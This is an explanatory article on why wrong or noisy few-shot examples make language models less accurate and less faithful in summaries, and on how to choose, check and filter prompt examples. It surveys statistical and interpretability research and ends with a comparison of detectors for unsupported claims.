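For coding, the researchers used problems that each model had failed on its first attempt, so the models were already at a disadvantage. Repeated wrong replies lowered scores further. On multiple-choice tests, the scores of three small open models fell by 10% to 42% after one wrong reply and by 24% to 62% after five. The models often repeated the planted error. On a difficult science test with two planted wrong replies, 45% to 87% of the errors by seven small models matched the planted one. With four options per question, chance alone would give about 33%.

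Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, one or two failed attempts at the same problem. The prompt told them to check each attempt first. These are averages over four sets of competition mathematics problems:

| Model | No attempt shown | One wrong attempt shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8 | 94.0 | −1.7 |
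| GPT-5 | 86.0 | 83.1 | −2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1 | 92.8 | −3.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7 | 46.8 | −13.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1 | 36.2 | −15.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7 | 17.5 | −33.1 |

The strongest models were much less affected than the small open ones. This may be partly because the problems were easy for them, since Cheng and colleagues had chosen problems that were moderately hard for open models. *Pigeonholing*, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro among its models, reported far larger average losses. Nam and colleagues limited how long Gemini could reason and didn't prompt it to check the earlier answer, so the set-up may explain the difference as much as the models do.

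Cheng and colleagues found that models told that an attempt was wrong were still generally much less accurate than models shown no attempt. In an arithmetic puzzle, the models' new solutions were also structured like the failed one, which suggests that the models were following its method even when they didn't copy its answer.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested a case closer to a few-shot prompt, where the wrong answers belong to other items. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, asked them to keep a running total over many turns, and altered some of the model's earlier totals. The more errors this history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even though it had all the information it needed for the next addition. Larger models were no less affected, but models that reasoned before answering were not affected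 by the earlier mistakes.

This may not conflict with the losses that Cheng and colleagues found in reasoning models. A model can easily redo an addition from the list of numbers, but it can't easily solve a competition problem again while ignoring a plausible failed solution. Reasoning may therefore help most when the model has a simple way to check its work.

When a model's score falls after wrong examples, part of the fall may also come from having examples at all. *From Harm to Help* (2025) gave five open reasoning models ordinary worked solutions to other problems. On a mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On a science test, the losses were 1% to 8%. *Pigeonholing* and *Contextual Drag* measure their main losses against prompts with no earlier answer, so those losses may include this effect, although Cheng and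 colleagues found that correct attempts generally improved performance.

None of these experiments on models from 2025 and 2026 measured the faithfulness of summaries. Yuan and Zhang's comparison of two-shot and zero-shot summaries did include GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, but it had no version with cleaned examples. Reasoning might help a summariser check each statement, because the source is in its prompt, as the list of numbers was for the models in the running-total test. But an added age or job title doesn't look like an error to a model that takes the examples as a guide to what the user wants. Finding out how current models respond would require a test with original and cleaned references, like the one Hegselmann and colleagues ran on GPT-4.

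## Why would a model that can do the task correctly follow bad examples?

Five noisy examples made Instruct Davinci less faithful on XSum without changing its weights, so the model must still have been able to write faithful summaries. One statistical explanation is that a language model continues a text as its likely author would, and noisy examples suggest an author who adds facts. Researchers have also looked inside networks for where a wrong example changes the answer.

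### Inferring what kind of writer produced the examples

A base model learns by predicting the next word of ordinary documents, and the best prediction depends on the kind of document. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses the word "concept" for what the parts of a document have in common. In short biographies, for instance, a nationality and then an occupation usually follow the name. A model that works out the concept from the opening sentences predicts the later ones better, so training favours models that can do this.

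The same skill lets a model learn from a few-shot prompt. One example that Xie and colleagues give is a prompt stating that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, which then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". Many words could follow, but the earlier lines make a nationality likely, and GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. They describe such a prediction as a weighted average over concepts:

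- P(output | prompt) = sum over all concepts of P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

The weight of a concept, P(concept | prompt), changes as the prompt adds examples. Xie and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the concept behind the examples eventually outweighs all the others. The model's top prediction then becomes the most probable one given where the examples came from, which may not be true. If the examples come from a writer who adds facts, an ideal predictor will add facts too, even if it could write a faithful summary in another setting.

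The proof treats each document as the product of a hidden Markov model, a simple random process that moves between hidden states and emits a word from each. It also assumes that the language model has learned its training data perfectly and that the data included the prompt's concept. Ordinary documents don't string unrelated examples together, so every join between two examples is slightly misleading. The result holds if, for every rival concept:

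- information in one example that separates the true concept from the rival > error from the joins

The left side adds up how differently the two concepts predict each word. Longer examples therefore help distinguish the concepts, and the inputs contribute as well as the answers. In a news prompt, the articles themselves would also be evidence about the writer, so a model might recognise BBC journalism from them before it reaches the first reference.

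Xie and colleagues checked the theory on small networks trained on 1,000 artificial documents generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. Larger networks of the same type also did better. In one setting, accuracy rose from 60% with four layers to 85% with sixteen. The networks failed to learn from examples when all the training documents shared one concept, or when the prompt's concept was missing from training.

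In one setting, a few examples made accuracy worse than no examples, and accuracy recovered only with more examples. The researchers suggest that the prompt's unfamiliar layout distracted the model at first. A fall in performance after a few examples therefore doesn't prove that the model has inferred that a bad writer wrote them. But the comparison with CNN/DailyMail makes layout an unlikely cause of the fall on XSum.

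### A worked example with noisy summaries

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for changing a belief in the light of evidence. In terms of odds, it reads:

- Posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of another, before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under the first hypothesis than under the second.

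Suppose a model has to choose between a careful writer and a writer who adds facts. Let the careful writer's summaries be unfaithful 3% of the time and the other writer's 63% of the time. These rates match the annotators' ratings of Instruct Davinci without examples and of XSum's references. The prior odds are invented. Say that, before any examples, the fact-adding writer is a 1 to 1,000 outsider:

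- Each unfaithful example multiplies the odds by 0.63 ÷ 0.03 = 21
- Each faithful example multiplies them by 0.37 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.38
- Three unfaithful and two faithful examples give 0.001 × 21³ × (0.37 ÷ 0.97)² ≈ 1.35

Odds of 1.35 to 1 mean a 57% chance that the examples came from the fact-adding writer. If the model writes like each writer in proportion to these chances, its summaries will be unfaithful 0.57 × 63% + 0.43 × 3% of the time, or about 37%. The table repeats the calculation for other mixtures of five examples:

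| Unfaithful examples out of five | Odds of the fact-adding writer | Predicted rate of unfaithful summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000008 to 1 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.0004 to 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.02 to 1 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.35 to 1 | 37% |
| 4 | 74 to 1 | 62% |
| 5 | 4,084 to 1 | 63% |

An unfaithful example is stronger evidence than a faithful one, because a careful writer would rarely produce an unfaithful example, while either writer could produce a faithful one. On these numbers, it takes about three faithful examples to cancel one unfaithful example.

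Annotators judged 23% of Instruct Davinci's five-shot XSum summaries unfaithful, so the prediction of 37% has the right direction and roughly the right size. This gives the theory little support because the prediction depends so much on the invented prior. Prior odds of 1 to 100 would predict 59%, and odds of 1 to 2,700 would predict the observed 23%. The calculation is more useful for showing that five examples can overturn a strong initial preference for careful writing.

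It also accounts for the contrast with CNN/DailyMail, since the table predicts no visible change when only one example in five is unfaithful.

For base GPT-3, the calculation needs more than two hypotheses, because without examples the model might not write a summary at all. Examples make a summary far more likely, which would explain why they improve its faithfulness on CNN/DailyMail. The same calculation can therefore produce a gain or a loss in faithfulness. This flexibility is also a weakness, because one can choose a prior to fit almost any result after seeing it.

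### Why repeated examples count for less

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a formula of this kind to the behaviour of real language models. In one task, the model had to label sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the examples used the three labels with their meanings switched. The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the switched label as the number of examples increased to 128.

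An ideal reasoner would count every such example equally. Earlier studies had found that language models gain less from each further example, so Bigelow and colleagues built a discount into the formula. It uses logarithms, which turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition:

- log(posterior odds) = b + γ × N^(1 − α)

Here N is the number of examples, b is the logarithm of the prior odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α is the discount. If α is 0, every example counts in full. If α is 0.5, four examples count as two and a hundred count as ten.

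Converting the odds back into a probability gives an S-shaped curve. When the model starts out strongly favouring the ordinary labels, the first few examples barely change its answers. The answers then change quickly near even odds and level off once the new labels are much more likely. The table for five summaries shows the same pattern, with little difference between zero and two unfaithful examples, a jump at three, and hardly any change after four.

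In the earlier illustration, a small discount of α = 0.1 would lower the predicted rate of unfaithful summaries from 37% to 22%, which nearly matches the observed rate. A discount of 0.5 would lower it to about 4%, and the prompt would need about 23 examples with the same mixture to make the odds even. These values of α are illustrative, because nobody has measured the discount for noisy summaries.

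For the switched labels, the formula's predictions for Llama 3.1 8B correlated at 0.96 with the model's probabilities. Besides varying the number of examples, the researchers added a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal state, taken from the difference between its states under switched and ordinary labels. This acted like a change in the prior, so the model needed fewer or more examples to adopt the switched labels.

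The correlation is impressive, but the test was easier than it looks. The formula has four adjustable values for each combination of model and task, including one for the added numbers. The held-out data came from different strengths of this internal change, so the formula didn't have to predict results for an untried number of examples. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted it to averages over 100 random prompts, which smooth out the effects of particular examples. Every example in a prompt supported the switched labels, whereas a prompt from XSum mixes faithful and unfaithful references.

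The discount may not be universal. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) reports that evidence grew in direct proportion to the number of examples in a much simpler task, where the examples showed whether to add, subtract or multiply numbers. That experiment also illustrates why some examples provide more evidence than others. The answer to 2 and 2 is 4 under both addition and multiplication, so this example can't distinguish them.

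### Reading an answer from the middle of a network

The statistical account describes a model's inputs and outputs. A rough picture of how the model computes its next word helps explain how a wrong example could affect the output. The model keeps a long list of numbers for each position in the text and updates every list in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions to the current one, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the current position into a probability for every possible next word.

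Researchers can apply that final step early, to the numbers from a middle layer. This method, called the logit lens, gives the answer the model would have produced if it had stopped at that layer. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) used it on 11 models and 14 text classification datasets. In the main test, the labels in the examples were all consistently wrong, so every sports story might be labeled "business".

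With 40 examples, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower with these wrong labels than with correct ones. Random labels lowered accuracy by 15 points, and making only half the labels correct lowered it by 12. The losses grew with the number of examples on most datasets, which may be why random labels did more damage here than in most of the tests by Min and colleagues, which used 16 examples. GPT-J increasingly gave the particular wrong label that the examples had taught, so it wasn't simply confused by them.

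In the early layers, however, predictions were about equally accurate with correct and wrong labels. They separated at what Halawi and colleagues call a critical layer. For GPT-J this came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. Beyond it, accuracy kept rising with correct labels and fell with wrong ones. The researchers then switched off parts of the later layers by setting their outputs to zero. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

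| Model and labels in the examples | Full model | Late layers off | Late attention heads off | Late feed-forward parts off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, wrong labels | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-J, correct labels | 65.5 | 64.0 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| GPT-2 XL, wrong labels | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT-2 XL, correct labels | 54.2 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 52.5 |
| GPT-NeoX, wrong labels | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |
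| GPT-NeoX, correct labels | 61.7 | 62.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |

Removing GPT-J's late layers made it ten points more accurate after examples with wrong labels, and nearly all of that gain came from removing the attention heads in those layers. So a better answer was available partway through the computation, and the later layers replaced it. Even without those layers, GPT-J was 16 points less accurate with wrong labels than with correct ones, so they can't explain the whole effect. For GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three models, the changes in accuracy after wrong labels were smaller than the standard errors of about 1.5 points.

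The answer in the middle layers seems to depend on the ordinary meaning of the labels. On a set of film reviews, Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". When the examples were wrong, stopping early gave better than random accuracy with the original labels but not with the new ones. This fits the idea that the model has a prior that the examples have to overcome.

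### Heads that copy wrong labels

Halawi and colleagues next looked for attention heads that could copy a wrong label. They used a toy dataset in which the examples might give tomato, garlic and kale the label "sport". When the new word was "beet", some heads in late layers drew information mainly from the labels of the other vegetables and raised the probability of "sport". The researchers switched off the five GPT-J heads that did this most strongly, about 1% of the total.

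Switching off the chosen heads closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and wrong examples across the 14 real datasets, with little loss when the examples were correct. Switching off five random heads made almost no difference. As expected, the chosen heads also raised the score of the wrong label well above that of the correct one, while random sets of heads favoured neither label.

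Switching off the same heads closed a smaller share of the gap, about 15% on average, for prompts in which only half the labels were wrong, which are more like a set of noisy references. Some of the remaining gap may involve heads that the toy dataset didn't reveal. Setting a head's output to zero can also disturb the rest of the network, so the experiment may understate the importance of these heads.

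Heads of this kind could explain why a wrong answer does more damage when its example resembles the new input, as Gao and colleagues found. The heads take the label mostly from examples of the same class, so a more closely related example should have more influence. They are a less obvious explanation for noisy summaries, because copying "34-year-old" from an example into a new story would produce a wrong age but wouldn't explain why a model chooses a different, plausible age.

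*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) found a similar sequence in newer small models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. The models had to infer a rule from the examples, such as which arithmetic operation an unfamiliar symbol stood for. One example in each prompt followed a different rule. Accuracy fell by 16 points on average and by as much as 58, and it still fell when the prompt had seven correct examples and only one wrong one.

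When the wrong example turned a correct answer into an error, the new answer usually followed the wrong rule. On the arithmetic task, it did so in 81% of such errors by Qwen3 4B and 71% by Llama 3.2 3B. Jiao and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect each rule from the model's internal activations and found signs of both rules in the early and middle layers. The logit lens showed a confident prediction only in the late layers. Switching off a few of the attention heads they identified improved performance by over 10%.

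Without examples, the models could only guess at these tasks, so they had no ordinary answer. The late choice between competing answers therefore also happens when an example doesn't contradict something the model learned in training.

### Copying a change instead of a word

A model that gives a new person a different age from the one in the example has copied the pattern of stating an age, not the age itself. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) studied a much simpler pattern of this kind. They showed models sums whose answers were all one too high, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", and then asked for 3+3.

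All six models tested learned to answer 7 at least some of the time, and they improved with more examples. Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 were almost perfect with eight examples. In the main test, the correct off-by-one answer never appeared among the examples, so the models couldn't have copied it.

To find the parts responsible, the researchers ran Gemma 2 9B on ordinary sums and on off-by-one sums, then moved internal values from one run into the other. If a transplanted value changed the answer from 7 back to 6, the part it came from had probably helped to add the extra one. They propose the following sequence:

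- At the equals sign in "1+1=3", the early layers have already prepared the ordinary answer, 2.
- When the prompt gives 3 instead, one group of heads records the difference at the position of the 3.
- At the last equals sign, after "3+3", another group retrieves that difference and applies it to the new sum.
- Heads in the final layers combine this with other information to produce the answer.

Six attention heads were mostly responsible for applying the change, but none of them added one by itself. One raised the score of the next number up, another raised the scores of all larger digits, and together the six made 7 the most likely answer.

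With 16 examples, the full model gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time. Ye and colleagues then replaced the six heads' outputs with those from a prompt of ordinary sums. The model answered every sum in the ordinary way, so off-by-one accuracy fell to 0. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect. Because the new values came from a run with correct sums, the experiment shows that these heads carry the difference between the two prompts. It doesn't show that a model without such heads would add perfectly.

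The same heads contributed to other tasks that shift an answer, including a letter cipher and multiple-choice questions whose answers all move one letter along. Ye and colleagues therefore warn that switching off these heads to make a model more truthful could also remove useful abilities. They see the wrong-label experiments by Halawi and colleagues as another case of the same two steps, in which a model computes the usual answer and then applies a change learned from the examples.

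This may be how a model picks up the habit of adding facts. In principle, some heads could record that a reference is more specific than its source, and others could make the new summary more specific in the same way. Extending the finding from arithmetic to summaries is an inference, because Ye and colleagues tested only artificial tasks in which the change was a shift, and they say that ordinary text still needs study. Adding an age to a summary also differs from shifting by one, which has a single correct result, because the model has to find the number itself.

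Another of their experiments suggests why the habit might go wrong. They gave Gemma examples of addition in base 8, where the answer is sometimes the same as in base 10 and sometimes needs an adjustment. Gemma learned something about the adjustment but not when to make it. It adjusted 7% of the answers that should have stayed the same. Among sums that needed an adjustment, it left both digits unadjusted in 68% of one type and 83% of another.

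A journalist also has to know a fact before adding it, but the prompt doesn't show this requirement. A model could therefore learn to add ages without learning when to do so.

### When the source has too little influence

The source is also part of the prompt, and it should push the model towards supported facts. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared how rules and evidence in a prompt affect the output. A rule might specify a format, while a piece of evidence might give a year. They built pairs of prompts that differed only in the rule or only in the evidence, and studied three models with seven or eight billion parameters.

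For each layer, they isolated the part of the attention output that came from the rule or evidence passage. Its effect on an output word is approximately:

- Change in the word's score ≈ sum over layers of (change in the passage's contribution × sensitivity of the score to that contribution)

Both quantities have a direction and a size, so contributions from different layers can reinforce or cancel each other. A passage has a large effect only if its contributions are big enough and mostly point in the same direction. This direct attention route accounted for 74% to 94% of the measured effect, for both rules and evidence.

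Passages that gave rules mattered most where the model chose a structure or what to include, and passages that gave evidence mattered most where it chose a fact. When Chen and colleagues blocked the route from a rule, the share of outputs in the required format fell from 100% to under 5%. Blocking the route from the evidence changed most of the facts the models had stated correctly.

They also used hallucinations from RAGTruth, a collection of model outputs in which annotators have marked unsupported statements. The models resumed writing just before the marked statement. About 62% of the time, the models gave the fact that the evidence supported, but this fell to between 8% and 14% when the evidence route was blocked.

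For cases in which the models still chose wrongly, the researchers strengthened the contribution from the evidence. As a control, they added a random change of the same size. The table combines the three models:

| Strength of the added contribution | Supported word chosen | Same, random change | Supported fact stated in the continuation | Same, random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 28.8% | 28.8% |
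| 1 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 41.2% | 27.5% |
| 4 | 32.5% | 5.0% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| 16 | 32.5% | 2.5% | 61.2% | 25.0% |

These hallucinations apparently occurred partly because the evidence had too little influence. That can't be the only cause, since two thirds of the word choices stayed wrong even with the added contribution at its highest strength. The contribution was more likely to correct a word choice when the supported word had been only slightly behind its strongest competitor.

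Chen and colleagues also tested few-shot prompts, in which the model must infer the rule from examples, on two classification tasks with the meanings of the labels switched. The examples acted through the same attention route as an explicit rule. Between 91% and 99% of their direct effect came from the labels, and only 2% to 11% came from the texts being classified (the shares overlap, so they can exceed 100% in total). If summaries work the same way, the wording of the references should have a much larger direct effect on the output than the articles paired with them.

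These findings suggest that noisy example summaries create a conflict at particular words between following the examples and staying faithful to the article. Suppose the examples begin with phrases like "A 34-year-old woman", and the new article describes a man hurt in a fire but doesn't give his age. After writing "A", the model can continue with "man" or with a number. The examples make the number more likely because it fits their structure, but any age the model gives will be unsupported by the article.

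This application is an inference, but one detail of the experiments makes it more plausible. When the researchers blocked the evidence route while a model was writing, the text usually changed before it reached the fact in question, with a median gap of six to eight tokens. The changes tended to occur where two words were almost equally likely. A small shift in wording can therefore lead to a sentence that needs a particular fact to complete it.

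These hallucinations also differ from the typical fault in XSum's references, because the evidence in the strengthening experiment contained a correct fact for the model to choose. The fire article doesn't give the man's age, so strengthening its influence can't supply it. Doing so could help only earlier, by making the model less likely to begin a phrase that needs an age. Stronger use of the source should therefore remedy misread facts more directly than added ones.

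### How the explanations fit together

The statistical account is compatible with the studies of networks. Bayes' rule describes how much a set of examples should change the output, and attention heads may be how the network makes that change. The ordinary answer in GPT-J's middle layers looks like the prior, and the late heads that override it look like the effect of the evidence. When Bigelow and colleagues changed a model's internal numbers, the change worked mainly in one layer and had roughly the effect that a change of prior should. However, none of these studies has shown that the heads for wrong labels or off-by-one sums calculate anything like odds.

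The networks depart from ideal reasoning in some respects. The order of independent examples shouldn't matter, yet Jiao and colleagues found that one wrong example did more harm in some positions than in others. Even the small networks that Xie and colleagues trained on artificial documents varied in accuracy by 10% to 40% when the same four examples were reordered. A formula fitted to averages can hide these differences, but a person who reuses one prompt will get the effect of its particular order every time.

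The effect of a single wrong example among eight is also hard to explain. A reasoner that assumed all the examples followed one rule, with an occasional mistake, would ignore the wrong one. A reasoner that copied the writer's error rate would be wrong about one time in eight, or 12.5%. That is close to the average loss of 16 points, although the average also covers shorter prompts. Copying the error rate can't explain a loss of 58 points, which suggests that some heads gave too much weight to one position.

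The statistical account also doesn't specify which writers the model considers. "A writer who adds ages" and "a writer who adds facts" could both have produced the same examples, but the first would lead the model to add only ages, while the second would lead it to add facts of many kinds. The heads that copy labels would instead make a summary repeat particular statements from the examples. Counting each type of error would therefore reveal more about the mechanism than a faithfulness score does.

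All the explanations predict that removing unsupported facts from the examples should reduce additions, so the fall from 14 to 8 errors in the test with cleaned medical summaries doesn't favour any one of them. Their predictions differ more on which other measures would help. If the statistical explanation is right, additional faithful examples should gradually outweigh an unfaithful one. If the main cause is attention to a particular position or a similar example, moving or replacing that one example could help more than adding several good ones.

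The theory doesn't settle whether more capable models should be more or less likely to follow noisy examples. Better inference should make a model quicker to recognise a noisy writer. Bigelow and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B needed only a few examples to adopt a personality in its answers, whereas smaller models often needed more. But further training in following instructions could give a model a stronger initial preference for faithful summaries, so it would take more noisy examples to override it.

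Most of the experiments used models with 20 billion parameters or fewer on tasks where one word or number decides the answer. Researchers can easily tell when a model has switched from "positive" to "negative", or from 6 to 7, but a summary involves dozens of word choices. The wrong labels and sums also conflict with answers the model can work out for itself, while an age added to a summary usually conflicts with nothing in the article. The late override in GPT-J may therefore be a poor guide to noisy summaries, where the model has no correct age to override and the faithful choice is to leave the age out.

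## How should prompt examples be chosen?

For a capable instruction-tuned model, the easiest way to avoid noisy examples is to use no examples. If the summaries need a style that is hard to describe, someone can check about five examples by hand. Automatic filtering is mainly for systems that pick different examples for each source, because the pool they pick from is too large for anyone to read.

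### No examples

A zero-shot prompt can specify the length and format and tell the model to use only the source. For a news summary, it might read:

```
Article: [source]
Summarise the article in one sentence of about 25 words. Begin with the main event.
Use only facts that the article states or clearly implies. If it doesn't give an age,
a date or a place, leave that detail out.
Summary:
```

Instruct Davinci scored 0.97 for faithfulness on XSum with an instruction that specified only the number of sentences. The extra lines here are a precaution of uncertain benefit. In tests by Simhi and colleagues, wrong examples led models to miss questions they had otherwise answered correctly, and an instruction to be factual recovered only some of those answers.

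Patient summaries are another reason to start without examples. GPT-4 left out slightly fewer key facts and used less medical jargon when the prompt had no examples. Hegselmann and colleagues say its zero-shot summaries were good because they departed from the doctors' style.

The main drawback of replacing examples with an instruction is less control over style. Zhang and colleagues wanted summaries of about 50 words, but Instruct Davinci consistently went over the limit, so they asked for 25 words and got an average of 52. Newer models probably follow length limits better. But house style also involves choices that are hard to put into an instruction, such as which details belong in the first sentence and how much knowledge to assume. Five XSum examples made Instruct Davinci's summaries more coherent, and an instruction may not reproduce all of that gain.

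### Checking existing examples

To check an example, split its reference into separate statements and look for the passage in the source that supports each one. Delete any statement that has no support, or replace it with something useful that the source does contain. Here is an invented pair:

- Source: "Work on the new roof began in March after storms let rain into the library's children's section. The council paid £240,000 for the repairs. Staff moved 3,000 books to a nearby school, and the manager, Ruth Hale, said readers could borrow them again from Saturday."
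- Reference: "A historic library in Whitby will reopen on Saturday after £240,000 of repairs. It closed in January when a storm tore off its roof."

| Statement in the reference | What the source contains | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The library is historic | Nothing | Delete |
| It is in Whitby | Nothing | Delete |
| It will reopen on Saturday | Readers can borrow the books again from Saturday | Replace |
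| The repairs cost £240,000 | The same figure | Keep |
| It closed in January | Nothing | Delete |
| A storm tore off its roof | Storms let in rain | Replace |

- Corrected reference: "Readers can borrow 3,000 library books again from Saturday, after £240,000 of repairs. Storms had let rain into the children's section."

The corrected version still opens with the news and is about as long as the original, so it shows the model much the same style. Someone should reread it before use, because cutting phrases from references easily makes them ungrammatical, as Filippova points out.

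If the house style requires a place name, the prompt writer should keep "Whitby" and add the place to the source text, in every example and every new input. For a news article, including the headline and dateline may be enough.

Careful checking is practical for a few-shot prompt because the same five examples can serve every later input. Hegselmann and colleagues' annotators each needed 12 to 18 minutes per summary. The doctors' summaries took longest, at 30 hours per annotator for 100 summaries, plus 6 hours of discussion to settle disagreements. At that rate, including discussion, checking five examples would take each annotator a little under two hours. Checking all 100,175 pairs in the dataset would take the two of them about 72,000 hours, or roughly 40 years of full-time work for one person. One-sentence news summaries should also take less time to check than these patient summaries,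 which averaged 113 words.

A second checker is worth the expense. Only 54% of the errors on the annotators' final list for the doctors' summaries had been found by both annotators before they compared notes. If every error had been found by at least one of them, each annotator had missed about 23% on average.

There is still little evidence that cleaned examples help GPT-4, so a large part of the reason to check five examples is that it takes little work.

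### Writing new examples

When the existing references need too much correction, a writer can write new ones from the source. Zhang and colleagues recruited six freelancers who had written blog posts, landing pages or product descriptions, and chose them based on their summaries of five trial articles. Each summary took about 12 to 15 minutes and cost $4, so five prompt examples would cost $20. At that rate, new references for XSum's 204,045 training articles would cost more than $800,000.

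| Summaries | Faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance writers | 0.93 | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci, zero-shot | 0.98 | 4.26 | 4.40 |
| The datasets' own references | 0.64 | 3.59 | 3.45 |

The instructions asked writers for summaries of about 50 words, written as if for a newsletter. In a pilot, the researchers had set a number of sentences instead, and the summaries varied greatly in length.

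Zhang and colleagues used these summaries for scoring and for comparison with the model, but did not put them in a prompt, so their value as examples is only inferred from their higher ratings. They scored 0.93 for faithfulness, so they would still need to be checked. Because the writers read whole BBC articles, a prompt that uses their summaries would also need to include each article's opening sentence.

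The style of the examples may also matter. Instruct Davinci often copied long runs of text, and about 92% of the words in its summaries also appeared in the article, compared with 81% for the freelancers' summaries. Examples in the freelancers' style would probably lead a model to reword more, which would also increase the risk of mistakes.

The model's own zero-shot summaries were at least as faithful as the freelancers', so they could serve as first drafts of the prompt examples. An editor could put five of them into the house style and check them against their sources. This should be cheaper than commissioning new summaries, although Zhang and colleagues did not test it.

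### Filtering a large pool by perplexity

Some systems search a large pool for examples similar to each new input, so their designers can't check every example by hand. Gao and colleagues propose Local Perplexity Ranking, which uses a language model to replace suspicious examples. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to the model:

- Perplexity = exp(−average log probability of the text's tokens)

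A wrong answer tends to be less expected than a right one. But a hard mathematics question with the correct answer can have a higher perplexity than an everyday question with a wrong answer. The method therefore compares each example only with similar ones:

1. Pick a candidate example in the usual way, at random or by similarity to the new input.
2. Find the candidate's four nearest neighbours in the pool.
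3. Calculate the perplexity of each of the five, taking the source and answer as one text, and sort them from lowest to highest.
4. Divide the candidate's position by five. If the result is at least 0.5, which means third place or lower, treat the candidate as suspect.
5. Replace a suspect with its nearest neighbour from the first two places.

Gao and colleagues tested this on the question-answering datasets into which they had planted wrong answers. These results are for examples chosen by similarity:

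| Test | Wrong answers in the pool | Score without filter | Score with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | None | 68.62 | 70.06 |
| SciQ | 60% irrelevant | 29.31 | 48.06 |
| SciQ | 60% plausible | 49.47 | 56.32 |
| Average of four datasets | 60% irrelevant | 18.08 | 28.08 |
| Average of four datasets | 90% irrelevant | 6.25 | 7.17 |
| Average of four datasets | 60% plausible | 29.55 | 34.48 |
| Average of four datasets | 90% plausible | 21.21 | 22.68 |

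The filter recovered about half of the SciQ points lost to irrelevant answers at 60% noise. At 90% noise, its average gain fell from 10 points to 0.9, because nearly all the neighbours were wrong too. The method assumes that most of the pool is clean, which isn't true of XSum.

For a rough estimate, suppose 76.9% of references are noisy, as in the 2020 audit, and noise in one reference is independent of noise in its neighbours. Then 27% of groups of five would contain no clean reference. Even if the ranking always put clean references first, about 47% of the examples the method selected would be noisy.

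The ranking is also unlikely to work that well for summaries. XSum's references are so short that they make up only about 5% of the text whose perplexity the method measures, and an invented age barely raises perplexity when it appears where a news sentence usually gives one.

Liang, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Debiasing for Noisy In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, propose a filter that does not need a mostly clean pool. It measures the model's average surprise at an answer (the negative log probability per token), first with the question and then without it. It also pairs the question with about 50 unrelated answers, to allow for subjects the model knows better or worse:

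- Fit ratio = surprise at the answer given the question ÷ surprise at the answer alone
- Cleanliness score = average fit ratio of the unrelated answers ÷ fit ratio of the stored answer

A high score means the stored answer suits the question much better than an unrelated answer would. The method then divides the scores into two overlapping groups and discards examples that probably belong to the lower-scoring group.

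On SciQ with 80% irrelevant answers, this raised the score from 18.56 to 75.34, about the same as with a clean pool. Local Perplexity Ranking reached only 22.82. With 60% plausible wrong answers, it scored 53.28, lower than the 58.45 with no filter, whereas Gao and colleagues had found an improvement in the same kind of test. The cause of this disagreement is unclear because the two teams' set-ups gave different scores even without a filter. For their main results, Liang and colleagues reported the better of two versions of their method, which makes it look somewhat stronger than a user should expect.

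Both filters have helped with short answers that are entirely wrong. In one test, 36% of the wrong answers that Liang and colleagues' filter missed were longer than seven tokens, compared with 12% of those it caught. A noisy news reference is even longer and mostly correct, so one added detail would barely change its average score.

### Using a trained error detector

A detector that compares a reference directly with its source suits partial errors better, but early results were poor. Hegselmann and colleagues asked GPT-4 to mark the unsupported spans in the doctors' summaries. With the best prompt, only 20% of the spans it marked matched a real error, and it found 21% of the errors, for a combined F1 score of 20.4 out of 100.

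Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, trained a detector with eight billion parameters for an easier task. Given a document and a claim, it decides whether the document supports the claim and writes an explanation. The scores below average the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims:

| Detector | Claims from XSum summaries | Claims from CNN/DailyMail summaries | Average of 12 datasets | Cost of 1,200 checks |
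|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | 79.0 | 84.9 | 86.4 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.7 | 87.9 | 86.1 | $15.30 |
| o3-mini | 81.5 | 64.4 | 79.2 | $5.90 |
| AlignScore | 68.0 | 45.7 | 75.6 | Not given |

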